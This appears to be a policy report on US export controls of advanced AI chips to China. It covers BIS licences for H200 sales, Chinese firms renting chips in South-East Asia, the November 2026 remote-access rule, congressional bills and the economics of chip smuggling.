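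These checks depend heavily on the buyer. A large Chinese cloud company has many customers, and a list that was accurate on the day of the application may soon be out of date. A military institute could rent machines through a civilian firm or a university. US officials cannot inspect a Chinese data centre without Beijing's cooperation, and a Chinese company can hardly refuse its own government access because of a promise to Nvidia.

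The rule also bars buyers that provide cloud services, and their cloud customers, from transferring the weights of a model trained on the chips to an undisclosed user without BIS's permission. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. Alibaba publishes the weights of many of its models, so it would apparently break this condition if it trained a model on licensed H200s and published the weights as usual. If BIS did not enforce the condition, a military laboratory could download them.

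Most of the conditions are therefore promises by the exporter, often about facts that only the buyer knows. BIS says it will "routinely" check the certifications, using whatever methods it thinks suitable. It will also consider an application case by case if the exporter commits to providing the certification before the chips leave. Exporters face legal penalties for false certifications, which gives Nvidia and AMD a reason to be careful. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* expected BIS to grant licences to exporters with "the courage and wherewithal to apply".

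### What BIS approved

The public knows about individual licences only because Congress released them. Export applications are normally confidential, but the Export Control Reform Act allows disclosure when secrecy would harm the national interest. On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted to use that power. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) calls the resulting disclosure the most detailed in the law's history.

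As of 11 May 2026, BIS had approved the sale of 879,868 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips, across 21 applications, to companies based in China or with a Chinese parent (Huamani and Rugaber, 2026, *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports*). Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell more than 3.4 million.

| Buyer | Chips approved | Share of total |
| --- | --- | --- |
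| Tencent and subsidiaries | 150,000 | 17.0% |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | 8.5% |
| Baidu | 43,000 | 4.9% |
| BYD | 4,000 | 0.5% |
| Other buyers | 607,868 | 69.1% |
| Total | 879,868 | 100% |

All four named companies are on the Defense Department's 2026 list of companies it regards as tied to China's military. Together they account for 272,000 chips, or 31% of the total. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) notes that some buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licences. The department had already listed Tencent in January 2025.

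BIS could approve these sales because the Pentagon's list mainly affects defence contracts and is not an export control. The January rule bars sales to any "military end user", a separate legal category that covers armed forces, police, intelligence bodies and organisations whose work is meant to support military uses. A company can have enough military ties to be on the Pentagon's list even if most of its business is games, shopping or cars. Still, BIS licensed these companies to buy powerful chips after the Pentagon had judged that they contribute to China's military.

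The records also raise doubts about how closely officials checked the parties. The committee reported that the risk of diversion was rated "low" in every application. Some of Nvidia's applications named two firms, Maginfra and New Matrix, which committee chairman Brian Mast called "fake companies" and suspected fronts for smuggling. Inquisitr relays reports that both had empty offices and connections to firms under US sanctions. Mast's wording left it unclear whether BIS had approved sales to them, and being named in an application does not prove that they diverted anything.

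### How many chips arrived

The committee's records list the shipments as "approved, not shipped", so they do not show that any chips had reached China by 11 May. Nvidia's accounts are better evidence. They show that its sales of Hopper chips to China rose from under $0.9 billion in the quarter to July to $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October. Stan's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) revealed the company's first H200 shipments in August.

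Nvidia does not publish the number of chips sold. If it received $25,000 to $35,000 for each H200, it sold roughly 70,000 to 95,000 chips in the October quarter. Including the most it could have sold in the July quarter raises the upper figure to about 130,000. Nvidia's deliveries would then equal about 8% to 15% of the number of chips BIS had approved for Nvidia and AMD combined. Nvidia would have delivered more chips if some were H20s, which are cheaper. The estimate excludes AMD's deliveries because its statement about the records gave no figure for them.

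On 17 November Colette Kress, by then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed Hopper products to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Patrick Moorhead, an industry analyst, said sales were low because Beijing had not authorised the imports. Nvidia still had US approval when it stopped, so it could resume shipments without a new American decision.

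### The approved chips in H100-equivalents

These chips can be compared with an American cluster by converting them into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same arithmetic. An H200 counts as one, because it has the same processor as the H100 with more and faster memory. An MI325X counts as about 1.3. The approved total equals 880,000 H100s if every chip was an H200, and about 1.16 million if every chip was an MI325X.

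| Group of chips | Number of chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 | 879,868 | 0.88–1.16 million |
| Nvidia's estimated deliveries | 70,000–130,000 | 70,000–130,000 |
| xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis, in 2025 | about 200,000 | about 200,000 |
| OpenAI and Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas, as planned | about 450,000 | 1.0–1.1 million |

If all the approved chips had arrived, Chinese companies would have received more than four times the computing power of Colossus as it stood in 2025, or about as much as the whole Abilene campus. The chips Nvidia delivered had closer to half the computing power of Colossus. These chips are also spread among several companies, so no single developer could use all of them for one model.

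Like TPP, H100-equivalents do not measure memory. In terms of memory speed, an H200 is equivalent to about 1.4 H100s, and the approved total is equivalent to at least 1.25 million H100s.

At the same assumed prices, all the approved chips together would bring in $22 billion to $31 billion, which Nvidia's data-centre business now earns in three or four weeks. Stacy Rasgon, an analyst at the investment firm Bernstein, called the H200 shipments to China "a rounding error" compared with the size of the market. That fairly describes their commercial importance, but the chips can matter more to Chinese buyers with few alternatives than they do to Nvidia.

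### Military use of commercial chips

China's armed forces buy American AI chips. *Silicon Twist* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined 24 public contracts from 2020 in which military units and state-owned defence companies bought AI chips. It identified 97 individual chips, nearly all designed by American companies. Public tenders show that military institutes and universities bought Nvidia chips after the 2022 controls, usually in small batches.

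These purchases show that Chinese military buyers value American chips and that it is hard to keep chips from a buyer who needs only a few. Recognising objects in drone footage, for example, may take only a handful of processors. Blocking the sale of 150,000 chips to Tencent would do little to stop an institute from getting eight through a distributor.

Links between large commercial buyers and the military therefore matter more in judging these licences. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against targets in the United States. Alibaba denied the accusation, and the newspaper could not verify it. Three weeks later the White House announced the H200 decision, and by May BIS had approved 75,000 chips for Alibaba. The approval is difficult to reconcile with the rule's ban on military support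 unless officials had come to doubt the memo, and they gave no public explanation for any such doubt.

There is no public evidence that the Chinese military has obtained a licensed H200. This is only mildly reassuring, because deliveries began in the summer of 2026 and outsiders would have trouble detecting military use. The military could use the chips remotely, without keeping any at its bases. A commercial developer could also train a model for ordinary customers and later let the armed forces adapt it, without giving them access to the original chips.

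For the largest sales, the security argument depends more on China's general AI capability than on military units acquiring chips. A stronger Chinese AI industry gives the military better models and tools, and more engineers to draw on. How quickly the military can put them to use is uncertain. The House version of a bill on chip sales would require the Pentagon to report on this every year.

### What more compute gives Chinese developers

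Chinese developers want these chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in a 2024 interview that his company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Both supporters and opponents of export controls can cite DeepSeek's experience. The company built a strong model despite the controls, but it used H800s that Nvidia had sold legally before BIS closed the gap in its rules that allowed those sales.

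DeepSeek reported that the final training run for its V3 model took about 2.8 million hours of H800 time. An H800 does arithmetic about as fast as an H200, so 100,000 H200s could in principle repeat the run in 28 hours. In practice it would take longer, because work divided among so many chips never runs at full efficiency. DeepSeek's figure also excludes the experiments that came before the final run.

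Extra chips probably help most with those experiments. Researchers with more compute can try more ideas at once and test them on larger models before choosing what to train. They can also use models to generate training data for other models, or have a model attempt problems repeatedly and train it on the successes. Both methods use a lot of compute. After training, the developer needs chips to serve its users. The H200's fast memory suits that work, and each H200 used for it can free another processor for research.

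More chips do not guarantee a better model, since a developer also needs good data, capable engineers and efficient software. Nor does every licensed chip add to the computing capacity available to Chinese companies. A company that would otherwise have rented the same capacity in Malaysia benefits mainly from lower costs and greater convenience. Officials have not published an estimate of the buyer's net gain for any of the 21 applications.

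### Whether the restrictions are adequate

On 20 November 2026, the day after the committee released the records, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that "the proper chip restrictions are in place". He saw no need for further limits on selling older Nvidia chips to China and noted that BIS had restricted remote access to the newest ones earlier that week. A BIS spokesperson defended the January rule, saying it imposed "significant additional national security-related requirements" on applicants. BIS also said that several agencies took part in licensing decisions and that Congress had received information on rejections as well as approvals.

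Critics in both parties interpreted the records differently. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House committee, said BIS seemed to have approved the licences "with little scrutiny". Chris McGuire, a former US official, found it "astonishing" that designated Chinese military companies accounted for over 30% of the chips, and doubted that the Commerce Department had carried out a serious review. His percentage is correct for chips approved for sale, but he was referring to chips sent to China, and the records do not cover deliveries.

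Rasgon took the opposite view. BIS had approved only about a quarter of the chips that the companies requested, so he did not think it was "approving everything they got willy nilly". That approval rate is weak evidence of careful review, because companies that expect BIS to cut their orders have a reason to ask for more than they need. A quarter of 3.4 million is also still roughly 850,000 chips. Better evidence would be BIS's reasons for refusing some buyers and approving others, and what its officials did to verify the promises about military use and remote access.

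Bessent's argument depends on the H200 being old. Its age does matter, because a buyer needs more machines and more electricity to match a modern cluster, and American developers can buy Blackwell and Vera Rubin systems. But each chip's disadvantage matters less when a buyer can get H200s by the hundred thousand. The January rule limits volume only relative to American purchases of the same product, and those purchases have no fixed connection to the amount of compute that would be dangerous for China to have. Officials who want to defend the limit on security grounds would need to specify that amount.

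Curtailing remote access also makes licensed sales more important, because a Chinese developer that can no longer rent Blackwell chips abroad has more reason to buy H200s at home. Nvidia's halt currently keeps new security harm from H200 sales low, but the rule did not require the halt, so this is not evidence that the rule is adequate.

### Bills on congressional review

Congress has tried twice to write its own limits on chip sales into the annual defence bill. The GAIN AI Act would have made chip companies offer their products to American customers before selling them to China. It passed the Senate in 2025, but negotiators dropped it from the final defence bill after lobbying by the White House and Nvidia, according to Lawfare. Republican senator Jim Banks, who sponsored the act, says the January rule adopted its core principles, which is plausible given the rule's supply certification.

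The AI OVERWATCH Act goes further by giving Congress a role in individual licences, which supporters compare to the review of arms sales. In a June 2026 letter promoted by FDD Action (2026), the lobbying arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, a coalition asked Congress to treat advanced chip exports as foreign military sales.

The House text, Mast's (2026) *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, is the stricter version. It would require BIS to send Congress each application at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in the summer. Congress could then block the sale by enacting a joint resolution. BIS would also have to certify that the buyer had not supported, and would not support, China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities. That is a tougher test than the January rule's ban on military end users, and a company on the Pentagon's list would probably struggle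 to pass it.

Mast's text would also cancel every existing licence to sell the covered chips to Chinese companies, including those for the 879,868 chips. BIS would have to refuse new licences until two weeks after the administration had given Congress a national AI strategy, which would have to include an estimate, as far as feasible, of what China could achieve with only its own chips. BIS would have to refuse every licence for the most powerful chips and for many chip models first sold after 1 January 2026.

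Congress would struggle to block a sale. A joint resolution needs the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, and the president would be unlikely to sign one against a licence that his own administration wanted to grant. Congress has never blocked an arms sale by joint resolution. The 30-day wait would probably have more effect, because lawmakers would learn the buyer and quantity before the chips were shipped.

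The Senate version is milder. Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) describes an 18-month ban on exporting the most advanced chips to countries such as China. For less advanced chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that a sale would not reduce US supply, reach prohibited users or allow unauthorised remote access. Banks says this would write the administration's existing policy into law. His summary does not mention cancelling existing licences or a special procedure for blocking new ones.

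Nvidia's critics gained support in November, after Huang resigned amid questions about his relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore computing company that US officials are investigating for possible diversion. On 3 December the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, Tim Scott, gave the last approval needed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act and two related bills to the defence bill. The version described in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) has the Senate's 18-month ban on Blackwell-class chips. The ban does not cover the H200, so BIS could continue to license it case by case.

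A senior House Republican released the text of the defence bill on 8 December, and the House could vote on it that week (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). The Senate must also pass it before it goes to the president.

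## Chinese companies renting US chips in other countries

A Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's Blackwell chips could still rent them in Malaysia, Indonesia or Japan. Remote access (using chips over a network without taking possession of them) was lawful in most cases until BIS restricted it on 19 November 2026. Renting gave Chinese developers better chips than the H200s that BIS was licensing for sale to them, and it avoided the need for Beijing's approval to import chips.

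### How an offshore rental works

Suppose a developer in Shanghai wants to train a model on 2,000 B200s. A cloud company in another country, such as Malaysia, orders servers containing the chips from one of Nvidia's manufacturing partners. Before November, the seller needed no licence, because the buyer is not Chinese and BIS was not enforcing a licence requirement for Malaysia. The cloud company installs the servers in its own building or in one leased from a landlord, who provides power and cooling. The developer signs a contract for the capacity, often for several years. Its engineers log in from Shanghai, upload their data and software, and download the trained model.

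When a Chinese company trains a model in a foreign data centre, sending the training data there takes much longer than sending the finished model back. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a petabyte of training data (a million gigabytes) takes more than nine days to transfer. A model the size of DeepSeek's V3, which has 671 billion parameters, would take about nine minutes at one byte per parameter. Some companies have carried the data by hand instead. In June 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* described four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases full of hard drives, because their employer had rented about 300 Nvidia servers in a Malaysian data centre.

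Renting chips abroad does not suit every job. Chinese law restricts the transfer of personal data abroad, so a company that wants to adapt a model to a Chinese bank's records may have to do the work in China. But a Chinese company with users in Jakarta or São Paulo would have a reason to rent machines near them even without US export controls.

### Who gained from renting

The operator gained a large customer willing to sign a long contract. Suppose it spends $50 million on 1,000 B200s with their servers and networking, charges $3.50 per chip-hour and keeps 90% of the chips rented. It collects $27.6 million a year, enough to cover the purchase in less than two years, before electricity, rent and interest. If it rents only half the chips, it collects $15.3 million a year and needs more than three years. One large customer can therefore determine whether the project makes money. The landlord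 also has a long lease on a building full of expensive equipment.

Nvidia earned roughly its usual margin on Blackwell chips from a customer headquartered outside China. The Chinese developer got access to the newest chips without paying for them up front. It could also stop renting when a better generation appeared, although a multi-year contract limits this.

Renting chips to Chinese companies has one security advantage for the United States over selling them. The chips stay outside China, so the data centre operator can cut off a customer in a crisis, whereas nobody can recall an H200 once it is in China. But the operator has to be willing to cut the customer off, and US officials may not know who the customer is. By the time the operator acts, the customer may already have downloaded any model it trained on the chips.

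### Known cases and their scale

When BIS announced its November rule, it did not estimate how much computing power Chinese companies were renting (EconoTimes, *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad*). The best public evidence is a few press reports about particular clusters.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported in November 2025 that Aivres, an American server company part-owned by China's Inspur, had sold 32 racks of Blackwell chips to the Indonesian telecoms company Indosat for about $100 million. INF Tech, an AI company in Shanghai, was to use the chips. A month later the *Financial Times* reported that Tencent was using most of the roughly 15,000 Blackwell chips acquired by Datasection, a Japanese company with a data centre in Osaka. In March 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that ByteDance planned to use 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia through a company called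 Aolani Cloud.

The table converts these clusters into H100-equivalents, counting each Blackwell chip as 2.3 H100s. It assumes that the 300 servers in the suitcase story held eight H100s each.

| Chinese customer | Host country or operator | Chips | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unnamed company | Malaysia | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| INF Tech | Indonesia (Indosat) | 2,300 | 5,300 |
| Tencent | Datasection of Japan | 15,000 | 34,500 |
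| ByteDance, as planned | Malaysia (Aolani Cloud) | 36,000 | 82,800 |
| Total | | 55,700 | 125,000 |

If all four went ahead in full, they would provide about as much computing power as the upper estimate of Nvidia's H200 deliveries to China in 2026. This comparison is rough because ByteDance's plan, which accounts for two-thirds of the total, may not have been completed, Datasection had other customers, and reporters have surely missed some rentals. The *Financial Times* reported in January 2025 that ByteDance had budgeted about $6.8 billion for AI computing outside China that year, enough for far more than one cluster. ByteDance called the report inaccurate. The newspaper also found that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their newest language models in South-East Asia.

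The cases show that renting was a normal source of compute for China's leading developers by late 2025, but they are not evidence of military use. INF Tech says its business is AI for finance and health care.

### Why export rules did not clearly cover it

BIS controls exports, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and transfers within a foreign country. All three were designed for things that change hands or cross borders. When a Shanghai company rents a server in Johor, the server stays where it is and the Malaysian operator still owns it.

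In 2009 BIS issued an advisory opinion that providing computing capacity through grid or cloud computing was not subject to the export regulations, and it reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley. BIS took a similar view of software that a foreign user could run on an American server but not download.

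The exemption always had limits. In May 2025 BIS warned that a company might need a licence to supply chips to a foreign cloud provider if it knew the provider would use them to train models for Chinese parties' work on weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. The warning did not cover ordinary commercial training. BIS had also tried to control trained models through the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which covered the weights of some advanced ones. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned cloud providers that they could be aiding a violation if a customer exported such a model without a licence. BIS never enforced that rule, and in November 2026 it removed the weights category. The controls still apply to the chips in a rented data centre, but not to the models trained on them, which can be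 sent to China.

### The guidance of 31 May 2026

Renting chips was a separate matter from buying them through a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary. BIS had required a licence for those purchases since November 2023, wherever the subsidiary was, but by early 2026 some exporters were asking whether the requirement still applied.

Their doubt came from how BIS had edited its regulations. The 2023 requirement was originally in section 744.23, which deals with end users. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule moved the part covering the more powerful band of chips into section 742.6, making it part of a worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule's new requirements. An exporter could argue that this meant the older restriction would not be enforced either. That would have been odd, because the requirement for the less powerful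 band had stayed in section 744.23 and was plainly still in force.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rejected this reading in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). It reasoned that the license requirement for companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent predated the AI Diffusion Rule, so the promise not to enforce that rule's new requirements had never covered it. The wording of the May 2025 announcement supports this argument. But BIS left the question open for a year, and a Chinese subsidiary in Malaysia had a strong incentive to place orders in the meantime.

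BIS also told genuine data-centre operators that, "until further notice", they did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had. This suggests officials thought some of the chips had already reached companies that should have needed a licence. The guidance did nothing about a Malaysian company that bought the chips itself and rented them to ByteDance.

The argument over whether there had been a gap continued in November. Representative John Moolenaar, in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), welcomed the new rule for closing "dangerous export control loopholes", while BIS called it "a logical extension of existing controls". The wording has legal consequences for operators. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS made several contestable claims about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that served Chinese customers.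 An operator accused over such a deployment could point to the 2009 and 2014 opinions, and BIS would have to explain why it needed a new rule if the old ones already applied.

### The end-use control of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is an interim final rule, which means it took effect on publication while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS attributed the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council.

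Its central provision is a new section 744.24. A company now needs a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips and servers if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data centre providing a significant volume of compute to companies that are headquartered, or have an ultimate parent, in a D:5 country or Macau. Significant means more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the sum of the chips' total processing performance. The data centre can be in any foreign country, including a close ally such as Japan.

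BIS controls the movement of chips and, by treating them as transfers, changes in how a foreign owner uses them, but it has not declared renting to be an export. If an operator in Thailand buys 2,000 B200s for Thai banks and rents them to a Chinese developer a year later, it needs a licence for the change under the new section, even if the original sale was proper. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to whoever has the chips by then, including someone who took no part in the original sale. A foreign server maker also cannot avoid the controls just because American parts make up only a small share of its product.

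The licence requirement covers both direct and indirect access, so renting to a Chinese user through a Singapore reseller does not remove the need for a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial a Chinese company faces if it wants to own the same chips in the same country. BIS has not published a limit on how much rented compute it might approve.

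Online shops and social media companies are exempt when they use the chips for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the products or videos that each user sees, because BIS considers these systems less of a threat. The exemption could matter a great deal to ByteDance, whose business depends on recommendations. But a cluster that ranks videos can train a language model at other times of day, so an operator would need to see what its customer is running or trust the customer's promise to run only recommender systems.

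### How many chips reach the threshold

Dividing 12,000,000 by a chip's TPP gives the number of chips at which the control begins to apply. The GB200 and GB300 are the Blackwell versions that Nvidia sells in racks of 72. The figures for all the chips come from Nvidia's published specifications.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed the threshold | As complete machines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
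| H100 or H200 | 15,800 | 760 | 95 servers of eight |
| B200 | 36,000 | 334 | 42 servers of eight |
| GB200 | 40,000 | 301 | 5 racks of 72 |
| GB300 | 60,000 | 201 | 3 racks of 72 |

At reported prices, 334 B200s cost $10 million to $13 million, a small purchase for an AI developer. INF Tech's cluster in Indonesia is about seven times the threshold, and ByteDance's planned cluster in Malaysia is more than a hundred times the threshold.

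A company below the threshold, with 759 H100s, could in principle repeat DeepSeek V3's final training run in about five months. But that would leave no capacity for experiments, and five months is a long time when competitors release new models every few weeks. The threshold therefore leaves small firms and university groups unaffected, while making it impractical for a leading Chinese laboratory to rely on a single cluster below it.

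A customer could stay below the threshold at each data centre by renting chips in several, so BIS counts "linked data centers" together. These are facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data over a network as a single whole. If an operator rents a Chinese customer 300 H100s at each of three unlinked sites, each site has a TPP of 4.7 million and is below the threshold. If the sites are linked, their combined TPP is 14.2 million and the operator needs a licence.

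This works better against training than against everyday use. Chips that train one model together have to exchange data constantly, so a customer that spreads the work across sites will usually want the sites linked. Answering users' questions is easier to divide. A Chinese chatbot company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected operators and send each question to whichever had spare capacity.

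It is also unclear whether BIS would add together the compute used by all the Chinese tenants at a site or count each tenant separately. Its summary of the rule refers to compute for "companies" headquartered in the listed countries, but its explanation refers to "an entity". An operator with ten small Chinese tenants may need a licence if BIS adds their use together, but may not if it counts them separately. Morrison Foerster advises companies to raise this question in their comments, and suggests that operators consider keeping machines for Chinese customers separate from the rest.

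### The "knowledge" test and existing customers

If a licence requirement depends on what a seller knows, the seller could benefit from asking no questions. US export law therefore defines knowledge to include being aware that something is highly probable, and officials can infer that awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. BIS also expects exporters, data centres and foreign chip factories to investigate who owns their customers.

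A distributor that ships 5,000 Blackwell chips to a month-old company in Kuala Lumpur cannot claim it did not know who the company's only tenant was. But the test of a distributor's knowledge applies at the time of each transaction, so one that made proper checks is in a strong position if the data centre operator later finds a Chinese customer. The operator, not the distributor, then needs a licence, and it may have no assets in the United States.

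Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions", which seems more likely to mean losing access to new chips than being fined over the old ones. That would be a serious penalty for an operator that wants Nvidia's next generation of chips, but less so for a company set up to own one cluster and run it until it wears out.

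### Licences for five countries

BIS separately requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them. It describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add other countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser. Goods already in transit had a conditional 30-day grace period.

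The country-based licence requirement does not apply if the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that this exclusion depends on monthly reports. The exclusion also covers only the country-based requirement. Microsoft can therefore fill a data centre in Johor without individual licences, but section 744.24 still applies if it wants to rent more than the threshold amount to Tencent there.

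The choice of countries has been criticised, and Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists it as an unresolved question, along with BIS's capacity to enforce the rule and the cost of compliance. Malaysia and Indonesia, both on the list, host some of the best-known Chinese rentals. Japan does too but is not on the list, presumably because BIS thinks chips are less likely to be diverted from there. Brazil is an unusual inclusion. TikTok has announced a very large data centre in the north-eastern state of Ceará, but BIS says it listed Brazil because of diversion.

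### Lost revenue and the advantage for American clouds

Malaysia has the most to lose. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that the country attracted RM123.5 billion (roughly $30 billion) of investment in data centres and cloud computing in the first nine months of 2026, and identifies projects that rely on Chinese demand as the ones at risk. Lenders had become nervous before BIS acted. On 13 November, *Malaysia says it is working with S'pore, US to curb chip smuggling* (Teoh, 2026) reported bankers' estimates that about half of the financing deals for planned Malaysian data centres had stalled. A smuggling investigation and the expectation of new controls had both contributed, so the rule is not the only cause of the financing problems.

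An industry source in Thailand said operators would have to spend more on verifying customers and might be left with unused capacity, according to The Nation Thailand's *US AI chip rules for 5 countries due Nov 19* (2026). Operators would need to know who owns each customer, who ultimately uses the machines and whether anyone is passing access on to others. Ordinary cloud services that do not use advanced AI chips should continue as before.

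The same source expected Amazon, Microsoft and Google to suffer least. A Thai company that wants to be sure of access to the latest chips may now prefer an American cloud to a local one that is waiting for a licence. This serves the US aim of having American companies control more of the world's compute, and it means the large cloud companies benefit commercially from a security rule. However, they lose some business because they too need a licence to serve big Chinese customers abroad.

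While chips are scarce, if a Malaysian operator no longer wants a rack, Nvidia can sell it to a buyer in Texas, but the operator cannot easily move its data centre.

### Evasion and Chinese chips

BIS has few ways to learn what a rented cluster is used for. An operator can measure how much electricity a customer uses and how much data it moves, but if the traffic is encrypted, the operator cannot tell from it whether the customer is training a language model or recommending products. The customer named in the contract may be a local company with a Chinese backer that the contract does not mention. Ownership checks will catch large public companies more easily than small intermediaries, and ByteDance and Tencent need so many chips that their rentals are difficult to hide.

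Chinese companies could also rent chips inside the United States. Section 744.24 appears not to apply to this, because the chips are never exported. The Information reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia chips from Oracle in the United States. An American data centre is at least easier for US officials to inspect than one abroad.

Chinese cloud providers in Thailand might also turn to chips developed in China if they could no longer expand with American ones, according to The Nation Thailand's source. Those chips would have to be available in quantity and run customers' software well enough, and using Huawei's would carry a legal risk. Some developers would probably do more of their work in China, using licensed H200s, older Nvidia chips and Chinese chips. The rule would then raise their costs and slow them down, but they could still replace some of the compute they used to rent.

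### Reactions in South-East Asia and Beijing

Malaysia's first response was cooperative. Trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said on 18 November that data-centre operators should comply with the US rules, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026), which also reports that the country had drawn nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021. Johari asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of operators that provide services to third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). The government planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had official word of the US requirements (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

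Malaysia's Prime Minister, Anwar Ibrahim, acknowledged the importance of American investment in the country's semiconductor industry. He accepted the US chip export rule for American companies but rejected limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). BIS did nearly the opposite by excusing American companies from the country licence. Malaysia can let Chinese investors build data centres, but it cannot exempt a non-American company from US rules on Nvidia chips. It also has to consider the penalties BIS has threatened for countries that tolerate evasion, which include import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls.

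In February 2025, a minister told Singapore's parliament that the government is not obliged to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, but will not condone companies that use their links with Singapore to evade them. This position allows cooperation against smuggling, but does not commit Singapore to policing who rents a server. Malaysia says it is working with both Singapore and the United States against smuggling. Thailand's government responded to the November rule by announcing a review of its effects.

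Beijing objects to US chip controls as an abuse of national security, and it can use Chinese law against companies that apply them. When BIS warned companies worldwide against using Huawei's Ascend chips in May 2025, China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped to carry out the measure could be violating Chinese law. A South-East Asian data-centre operator that drops a Chinese customer to satisfy BIS might face a similar threat, especially if it also does business in China. But Beijing has also discouraged purchases of Nvidia chips to help domestic suppliers, so it has reasons both for and against defending its companies' right to rent them.

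### The Remote Access Security Act

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could control a foreign person's remote access to a listed item directly, as it already controls exports, re-exports and transfers. The House of Representatives passed one version in 2024 and another, by 369 votes to 22, in January 2026. The bill then went to the Senate and was not yet law when BIS issued its November rule, which relies on the older powers over shipments and transfers.

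The new power would make the most difference where no chip has moved. BIS could require a licence for a Chinese company to use a cluster in Virginia, or one that an operator in Johor installed years ago. It would also have a stronger legal case against an operator who argues that renting out a machine is not a transfer. For cloud companies, a foreign customer's login could require a licence, and the burden would depend on where BIS set the threshold.

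## Illegal diversion of chips to China

Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country that US export rules do not allow. Until November 2026, a Malaysian data centre could lawfully rent Nvidia servers to a Chinese developer, but sending the same servers to China without a US licence was already illegal. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025. That is at least five times the computing power of the H200s that Nvidia seems to have delivered under licence in 2026.

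### The price gap

Export controls make restricted chips scarce in China, so they sell for more there than in Singapore or California. Epoch AI estimates that they resell for roughly 1.5 to 2 times what the server maker charged. Individual deals vary more widely. One broker reportedly resold $180 million of chips for $230 million, and another sold chips worth about $50 million for $103 million.

Suppose an intermediary buys 1,000 chips for $30 million and resells them in China for 1.5 to 2 times that price. It makes $15 million to $30 million before paying for transport, helpers and lost shipments. Nvidia earns about $20 million on the chips, the same as if they had stayed in Malaysia. The intermediary gets the extra profit from breaking the law, and Nvidia benefits from the diversion only if it could not have sold the chips to someone else.

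The Export Control Reform Act allows civil fines of up to twice the value of the transaction. Let *V* be the price the intermediary paid, *k* the resale multiple and *p* the chance of having to pay the maximum fine. Ignoring other costs, diversion is profitable when:

(k − 1) × V > p × 2V, or p < (k − 1) / 2

At a multiple of 1.5, the deal stops being worthwhile once the chance of a fine reaches 25%. At a multiple of 2, the threshold is 50%. Epoch AI's middle assumption is that about 25% of diverted compute is discovered, with a range of 10% to 80%. That share includes cases that only journalists have uncovered, so the chance of a fine is lower. Fines alone would therefore deter few intermediaries.

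Prison is a stronger threat. Conspiring to violate the act carries up to 20 years, according to *Three men charged with illegally smuggling advanced AI chips into China*. But many of the people involved live outside the United States, and reselling export-controlled chips is legal in China.

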